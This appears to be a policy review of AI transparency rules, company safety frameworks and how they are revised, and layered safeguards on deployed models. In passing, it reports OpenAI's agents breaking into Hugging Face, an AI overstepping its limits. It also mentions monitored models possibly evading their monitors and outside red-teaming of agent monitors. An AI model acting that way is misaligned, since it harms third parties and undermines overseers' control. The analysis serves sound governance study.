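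The companies faced little legal risk at that point because the AI Office could not take enforcement action until August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Repeating the search after August 2026 would test the rule much better, because any rise could be compared with the count from before fines were possible.

Blankvoort and colleagues found four labelled summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also assessed a similar file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. They scored each document on up to 242 items, such as whether it named a contact or identified the largest datasets. They then calculated average scores for transparency and usefulness, giving more weight to important items. The Swiss summary did best, with 92.9% for transparency and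 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's file scored 33.3% and 24.5%, though Microsoft had not called it a summary under the act, and Phi-4 is old enough that the company has until 2027 to comply.

These scores mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form, since outsiders cannot check the contents against the data. They also depend on how much a developer has to disclose. Bria AI said that it trained only on licensed data, so much of the template did not apply, and it earned an A for usefulness. One evaluator scored each document and the other checked the work, so the two did not score independently. Even so, the gap between Microsoft's file and the rest is too wide to be explained by scoring.

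xAI has challenged a Californian duty of this kind in court. California's AB 2013, which the state enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece in favour of the law, report that xAI invokes its right to free speech and its intellectual property, and argued in the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. They compare the law to an ingredient label. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

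Even if the state wins, the required disclosure would be limited. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might find out from the summary which dataset to check and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measurement of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users. They published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, the latest listed in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

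| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents; companies could object to scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports, which could contain new information | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on the other six | 41 | 95 |

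The rise in 2024 partly reflected new disclosure. The indicators were unchanged, and every company scored in both years published new information, covering 16.6 indicators on average. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to the new method, which let companies earn points by disclosing facts directly to the index. The ranking had no legal force, yet it got companies to publish more within seven months. Some of the new information was easy to disclose, such as a statement that they had not used human labour to create training data.

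The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The published group averages imply that these four companies averaged about 22 points and the nine returning companies about 49, so the newcomers would account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

The other half reflects both stricter questions and less disclosure, and the total scores don't show how much each contributed. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All six faced the same new indicators, so the stricter standard alone is unlikely to explain Meta's and Mistral's losses. The most direct evidence of a decline in disclosure is that some companies withheld facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed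 the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The companies were least open about training data, computing, and how people use their models. They disclosed much more about tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies reported many tests but often said too little about their methods for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that saw the questions in training may be recalling the answers, in which case a high score overstates its ability.

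Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their rules for users. The code was only months old, so the difference probably arose because more open companies chose to sign, not because signing made them more open. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers all scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did.

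The index also influenced the rules it is now used to judge. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on its first edition for the EU act's transparency requirements. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also worked on the EU code and California's policy report, so the index's agreement with the laws partly reflects the same people's views.

### Cards by the million

Most AI models come from outside the handful of companies in the index. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected every public repository on Hugging Face as of 2 September 2026, a month after the EU could begin fining providers of general-purpose models. The repositories held about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications. The researchers searched the cards for the AI Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two people separately sorted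 the matches into categories and agreed in 96% of cases (a kappa of 0.93). Most of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the language code for Arosi.

Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the act in a relevant way. About four in five of those contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that they complied, while others said that users in the EU were responsible for complying. The statements focused on who was responsible and seldom explained how anyone had met the requirements. On the discussion pages, 15 threads alleged a breach of the act, ten of them opened by a single user whom others sometimes reported for spam.

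The tiny percentage shows that, in the first year of European duties, developers almost never named the act in the place where most of them document their work. It does not measure non-compliance. A developer can meet the act's requirements without naming it, the researchers left out cards in other languages, and many repositories on the site hold small or specialised models that fall outside the duties on general-purpose models. Open-source exemptions cover others. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found some confusion about the law. One owner claimed exemption under a threshold of 10^23 operations in the act, but that number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

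Popular open-weight models almost always have a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that were most downloaded on Hugging Face as of January 2026, and found cards for 498 (99.6%). Of the 500 models, 75.2% had a card with safety information, but only 21.2% had one that referred to an acceptable use policy. Cards are less common across the whole site, where Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card file for only 66.4% of models.

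The cards varied greatly in detail. Chae and colleagues counted safety-related words in each card, using a list based on the American government's framework for generative AI risks. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts, and cards resembled others from the same developer more than cards for equally popular models. Companies have therefore converged on publishing cards but not on their contents. The word count is a crude measure, since a developer could mention biological weapons several times without testing for them.

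### When more pages add little

Many of the safety sections that Chae and colleagues read warned that a model "may generate harmful content" but did not describe any tests or observed failures. Such a warning is weak evidence of testing, because a developer can write it without running any tests. For example, if 95% of developers who tested carefully include the warning, and so do 95% of developers who did not test at all, then by Bayes' rule seeing it should not change a reader's estimate of whether the developer tested.

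A sentence is informative when a careless developer would find it hard to write. For example, "Outside testers made the model give dangerous instructions in 12 of 200 attempts over three weeks" commits the company to numbers that someone could check. By contrast, the Phi-4 file's answer to whether public data was used in training was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which leaves the question unanswered.

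Detailed disclosures can also provide the wrong kind of information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that rules on training data reveal some of what went into a dataset but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it. Two developers could both truthfully report using web text, even if one had filtered it carefully and the other had barely looked at it. The EU's documentation form has fields for filtering methods and the reasons behind design choices, but those answers go to regulators on request.

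Chae and colleagues identify a similar gap for open-weight models. Developers often train a model on the output of another, so the way it refuses or complies with requests may come from a model that its card never mentions. A company building on the model then cannot tell which faults the model may have inherited. They propose a standard safety card that would name these source models, describe how the developer trained the model to behave safely and report tests under realistic attack. They add that a card only provides information, so a developer who wants to forbid a use needs terms that bind the user. However, 61.4% of the 500 models carry permissive licences, which leave little legal room for such restrictions.

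A longer report can still be better if the extra pages contain methods and unfavourable results, but length also makes it harder for readers to find the two or three findings that matter among hundreds of routine scores. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but treats a vague summary and a precise one almost alike.

### Models used inside the company

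Companies publish these reports when they release a model, so a model used only internally can go without one. Such models may write the company's code, run its experiments or produce training data for their successors. They can cause harm before any customer sees them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

SB 53 partly covers internal use through the risk summaries that large developers send to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need the information, and the state has exempted these summaries from its public-records law. The EU code requires signatories to describe, in their confidential reports to the AI Office, how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither text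 specifies what a developer should say about such use.

Earlier authors counted systems available only inside a company. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged tasks there, such as AI research, safety tests or maintaining the software that trains other models, even if the public can also use it. This is sensible, because a model with permission to change a company's training code is more dangerous than the same model in a customer's chat window.

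Under their proposal, developers would report on four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few tests of programming and AI research, and their share of the company's internal computing for running models.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
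- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them deceive the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Several of these questions would be hard to answer with boilerplate. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes to its training process in one quarter and 40% in the next, regulators would know that oversight was declining, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

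Companies have reasons to keep such figures private. A jump in internal computing could reveal a new model months early and push rivals to speed up. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the monitored model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries or ratios, delaying sensitive items, and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They argue that companies already disclose some of this information. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model.

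The proposal is untested, and its best example supports inspection more than publication. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. He found them because he had access to the systems, which a quarterly summary would not have given him. Summaries would have to be specific to be similarly useful, and companies most want to withhold the specifics. Charnock and colleagues accept that even confidential reports could expose a company to awkward questions from regulators, but think the company is better off finding a dangerous practice before an accident than after one.

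## Company safety frameworks and their revision

A company's safety framework sets out in advance how it will respond to the test results it reports in its system cards. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which the company names a dangerous capability (the threshold), promises to test for it, and states which safeguards it must have in place before it develops the model further or releases it. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it can reliably block such requests.

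### One threshold from text to action

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. Its rules for released models mainly concerned attempts by people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make chemical and biological weapons.

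Full tests are slow, so the policy also specified when to run them. Version 2.2, which Zhu quotes, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had improved fourfold in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help determine the risk, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

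Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision of the policy, describes the work involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to build misuse classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure partners selling access to the models ran the same classifiers. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says staff who propose loosening a safeguard are now often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

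Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something like the policy. He has a stake in such policies, having helped develop the idea in 2023, but he also reports failures. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. He worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

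His account is some of the better evidence that a framework can change what a company does. No law required Anthropic to follow its framework in May 2025.

### From company policy to legal duty

Karnofsky and METR developed the idea partly as a way to try out practices that regulators could later require. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as evidence that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt their own. This influence seems likely for OpenAI, whose framework came three months after Anthropic's, though the idea was already circulating among several companies.

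At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies publicly promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, counted four companies that had published a framework by its definition and 13 others that had promised to do so by that deadline. Zhu's study lists first frameworks or drafts that Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia published between 3 and 17 February 2025.

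This passes the timing test more clearly than anything in the White House commitments. Seven companies produced the promised document within about two weeks of the deadline, which seems the only likely reason for so many to do so at once. However, six signatories (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had still not published theirs when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the documents.

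The EU code made a safety framework part of the standard way to comply with a binding law. A signatory whose model poses a systemic risk must assess its framework at least every twelve months and send the AI Office each update within five business days. Each update must come with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The text in AGORA's archive leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

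California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The act's good-faith exception covers a developer's statements about its framework, but not a failure to follow the framework. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and a complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has since raised that question.

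### When a company's own words become enforceable

Suppose a company commits in its framework to four weeks of outside testing before every major release, then releases a model after only two. Under SB 53, the state can now take it to court. If the company had written only that it "may invite outside experts where appropriate", the same release would not violate the framework. The duty to comply therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make weaker ones.

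Anthropic responded by publishing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the company will use this document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

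| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting SB 53 and other legal requirements | Anthropic's view of best practice |
| Risks covered | Cyber-attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation, in early form, since March 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research |
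| Duty to follow it | Yes, under SB 53 | None under the same clause, if only the compliance framework counts |
| Record of changes | A changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions | Anthropic has kept all versions public and marked up every edit in most recent ones |

Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework probably leaves it outside SB 53's duty to comply, although the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. In July 2026 Anthropic changed a threshold for automated AI research in its compliance framework to match a change it had made to its voluntary policy 16 days earlier. A company can therefore revise its voluntary policy first and then change its legal obligation to match, as long as it publishes a justification.

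Anthropic's wording on security audits became firmer but much less specific when it moved from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security, and said that Anthropic expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample audits of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped the passage. The compliance framework instead says that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is firmer because it describes something Anthropic already does. A regulator could show a breach if Anthropic had done no independent review, but would struggle to show that a weak review broke the promise.

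OpenAI also has a second document. It published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Several groups have described what the frameworks have in common. METR listed their shared elements in August 2024 and has since updated the list, but it did not score the companies. Companies have converged on frameworks that explain how they find and assess risks, and that set thresholds, safeguards, conditions for pausing and rules on who makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues set out to assess how much each company promised under these headings. Most of the researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

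The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. They gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, with less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher first assessed three of the four groups of criteria, another assessed governance, and two more reviewed the results. They weighted the criteria by importance and took the plain average of the four group scores. Anthropic's overall score, for instance, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

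| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
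| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median company scored 18%. Scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues measured a practice only a few years old against industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best provision any competitor had on each criterion would score 54%. Because at least one company has already committed to each of those provisions, the others cannot easily call them impractical.

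The gap was widest on governance. Most companies described clear rules for deciding whether to release a model, but few gave anyone the power to object. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored well for having an advisory group that reviews safety evidence, but its leadership can decide without it. Some of the best provisions came from smaller developers or companies outside the leading group. Nvidia, for example, promised regular safety drills, and G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance.

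Nearly every company lacked a process for finding risks that nobody had yet listed, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often depended on vague words such as "severe" or "acceptable". This matters more once a law requires companies to follow their frameworks, because a prosecutor cannot easily prove that a company exceeded a vague threshold.

The scores have serious limits as a measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little can score below a careless one that writes well. They also checked whether a framework contained a process without judging its quality, so a threshold set far too high would still earn marks. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but the rating site AI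 Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, dropped those thresholds.

### How often companies change their promises

Scores like these describe a framework on one date, but companies keep revising their frameworks. Zhu's study, published in September 2026, measures what happens to individual promises in these revisions and how much of this a reader could learn from the company's own explanation.

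Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that he could retrieve. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. He counted a change as material if it altered the scope of a promise, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, for example. He did not count rewording that left a promise's force unchanged.

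He then compared each material change with the company's changelog, announcement or marked-up copy. He called a change "announced" if a reader of that account alone would learn that the promise had changed and in which direction. If the account mentioned only the general subject, without saying what changed or which way, the change was "partially announced". If it did not mention even the subject, the change was "silent". From these he calculated two rates:

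strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

If a company makes ten material changes to its safety framework, clearly announcing four, vaguely mentioning three and omitting three, the rate of unannounced changes is 60% under a strict count that includes the vague mentions and 30% under a lenient count that excludes them.

Eight of the twelve pairs of framework versions came with some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies clearly announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes partially announced ones, is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 30%. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no explanation for any of them, so Zhu could not calculate its rates.

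| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of traced changes that weakened or removed a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
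| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing promises (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu left out 173 newly added promises because they have no earlier version to compare. If those count as improvements, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. The right figure for the frameworks as a whole lies somewhere between the two, because a new promise to publish a report may be worth less or more than the one it replaced. The 75% figure fairly describes what happens when a company changes a promise it has already made.

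Some small changes in wording had large effects. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version kept the acceleration but dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described such definitions as "sharpened". OpenAI's early framework committed the company to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file removed words from the scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier.

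Companies also failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling better than simple oversight, which would affect weakenings and strengthenings alike, but makes no claim about intent. On the lenient rate, however, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%, so companies seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely.

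### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. He then ran the coding three more times with Claude and re-examined 249 results on which any run disagreed. Two other Claude models checked a sample. All these models come from one of the companies under study, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between trained people would be.

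The two models agreed well on whether a promise had weakened, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. Their score against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

The re-examination lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The rates also depend on the unit of counting, since a company that splits one promise into three sentences can appear to make three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks instead of single promises, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. It is therefore safer to say that readers miss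 about half to two-thirds of what changes than to rely on the exact 64%. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether that share is unusually high.

A longer company account was not more informative, but listing more separate items seemed to help. Eight pairs are too few to be sure. Marked-up copies solved most of the problem, but only Anthropic publishes them. It has done so for five revisions, though not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one of the marked-up revisions in full and found that the markup showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history clearly announced only three.

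Zhu argues that current rules require the wrong disclosures, and proposes that companies list every material change to their frameworks, with its direction. California requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed, and the EU code accepts a changelog that describes how and why it changed. Neither requires the list Zhu proposes. Producing it would take little work, since a company already knows what it edited. Companies could still comply for show, for instance by listing every trivial edit and leaving readers to find the changes that matter.

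### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The revision that attracted the most attention was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and explained the revision at length.

Anthropic had been weakening the pledge for some time. In the first version, it committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not apply ASL-3 safeguards at once. Zhu classes this change as silent. Version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to pause training in one case, if a model matched the capabilities that required ASL-3 security before that security was ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay development only when it has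 clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, and only while it believes it still has a significant lead.

The old pledge was also conditional from the start. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an escape clause first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for disaster. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

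Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, so a pause would not have persuaded others that danger was near. Governments had moved slowly, and the American political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards needed for more advanced models also looked impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

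Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed any of the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he did not want it to keep working under that incentive. If he is right, a framework with severe consequences may produce worse risk assessments, and a law that adds a fine would strengthen the same incentive.

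Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself against, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and committed to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective at a similar cost. Its earlier commitment to protect the weights of more capable models from state hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry.

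The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he sees the policy as something to improve through use rather than as an oath.

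Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, reacted negatively at first and then more favourably, but kept several objections. They argue that a pause or a visible breach of the pledge would have drawn public scrutiny that a report admitting high risk will not. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports get outside review only in narrow circumstances. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve releases above a certain capability. If competition is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

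They also consider two alternatives to dropping the pledge. Anthropic could have kept it and paused, which the company believed would give the lead to less careful competitors. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that the extra risk was small. They prefer an openly explained change to a pledge that the company was unlikely to honour. That is reasonable if the company would never have honoured the pledge, but the change leaves outsiders without a fixed commitment against which to judge later decisions. The best evidence is what Anthropic does when caution costs it money. Two months after dropping the pledge, it limited access to Mythos, so it was still holding models back despite the weaker wording.

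### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Microsoft provides the clearest example of a company reducing a commitment to the legal minimum. Its 2025 framework committed it to discuss improvements every six months. The February 2026 version requires this at least every twelve months, and Microsoft wrote in the changelog that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both set a yearly minimum.

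Other evidence suggests that the law did not cause companies to weaken their promises. Among the changes to existing promises that Zhu traced, 78% of those made before SB 53 took effect weakened the promise, compared with 72% of those made afterwards. Anthropic gave competition, not liability, as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause, and the pledge was in its voluntary policy, not in the document it had written for California. The act's fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest companies. Lawsuits and bad publicity would probably cost more.

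There is no sign that the law made companies more open about their changes either. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 for which companies gave an account, and 67% in the five after. The rise may mean nothing, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups and the revisions differ in kind.

The law seems to affect which subjects companies address more than how much they promise about them. Anthropic's rewritten voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or refers to hacking. Its compliance framework still covers all of these because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include them. A company cannot legally drop such a subject from its compliance framework, but it can raise the threshold if it publishes a justification.

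A better test would compare how the wording of compliance documents and voluntary policies at the same companies changes over several years. Outsiders cannot yet do this for Anthropic's first seven months under the act because the company has withdrawn the versions of its compliance framework that it used before July 2026.

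## Safeguards on models, model weights and generated content

Anthropic's safety framework led it to strengthen the safeguards on its models in May 2025, and OpenAI has since done the same several times under its own framework. Experts can measure technical progress on safeguards unusually directly, by attacking a protected model and recording how long it takes to break through. Governments also asked companies to guard their model weights and to mark AI-generated content. Outsiders can see very little of how companies guard their weights, but anyone with the right software can check a file for a mark.

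### The layers on a deployed model

OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe how several safeguards work together. Suppose a user asks an OpenAI model for help breaking into a company's network. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. Other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender. For the riskier of these, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it can without giving the dangerous details.

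If the model starts to help anyway, separate programs can block its answer. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner decides which category of risk the text belongs to and whether to block it. OpenAI uses the same design for biology. In June 2026 it added "activation classifiers", which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), if the activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check has cleared or blocked it.

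Account monitoring means tracking a user's behaviour over time. OpenAI tracks the risk from each account, and staff review some of the most worrying ones. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. Tiered access limits a model's riskiest abilities to people, such as security researchers, who have proved who they are and why they need them.

| Layer | What it stops best | Main weakness |
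|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreaks; anyone who holds the weights can remove it cheaply |
| Activation classifiers | Harmful answers while the model is writing them | OpenAI must train them separately for each model |
| Topic classifier and safety reasoner | Harmful exchanges that the model did not refuse | Many false alarms |
| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts, and harm spread over many requests | Banned users may return under new identities |
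| Tiered access | Anonymous use of the most dangerous abilities | A vetted user may turn out to be malicious |

Adding a safeguard helps most when it catches what the others miss. If refusal training and a classifier each independently miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If both miss the same requests, the classifier adds nothing and 10% get through. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

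### What the rules leave to the company

The EU code requires signatories to put appropriate safeguards on a model that poses a systemic risk, and the safeguards must hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The leading companies already used most of these. Signatories must describe the safeguards and their limitations in confidential reports to the AI Office, so an official could at least question a weak choice.

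California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers, who could apparently rely on refusal training alone if they promised nothing more in their frameworks. The New York and Illinois laws impose similar duties.

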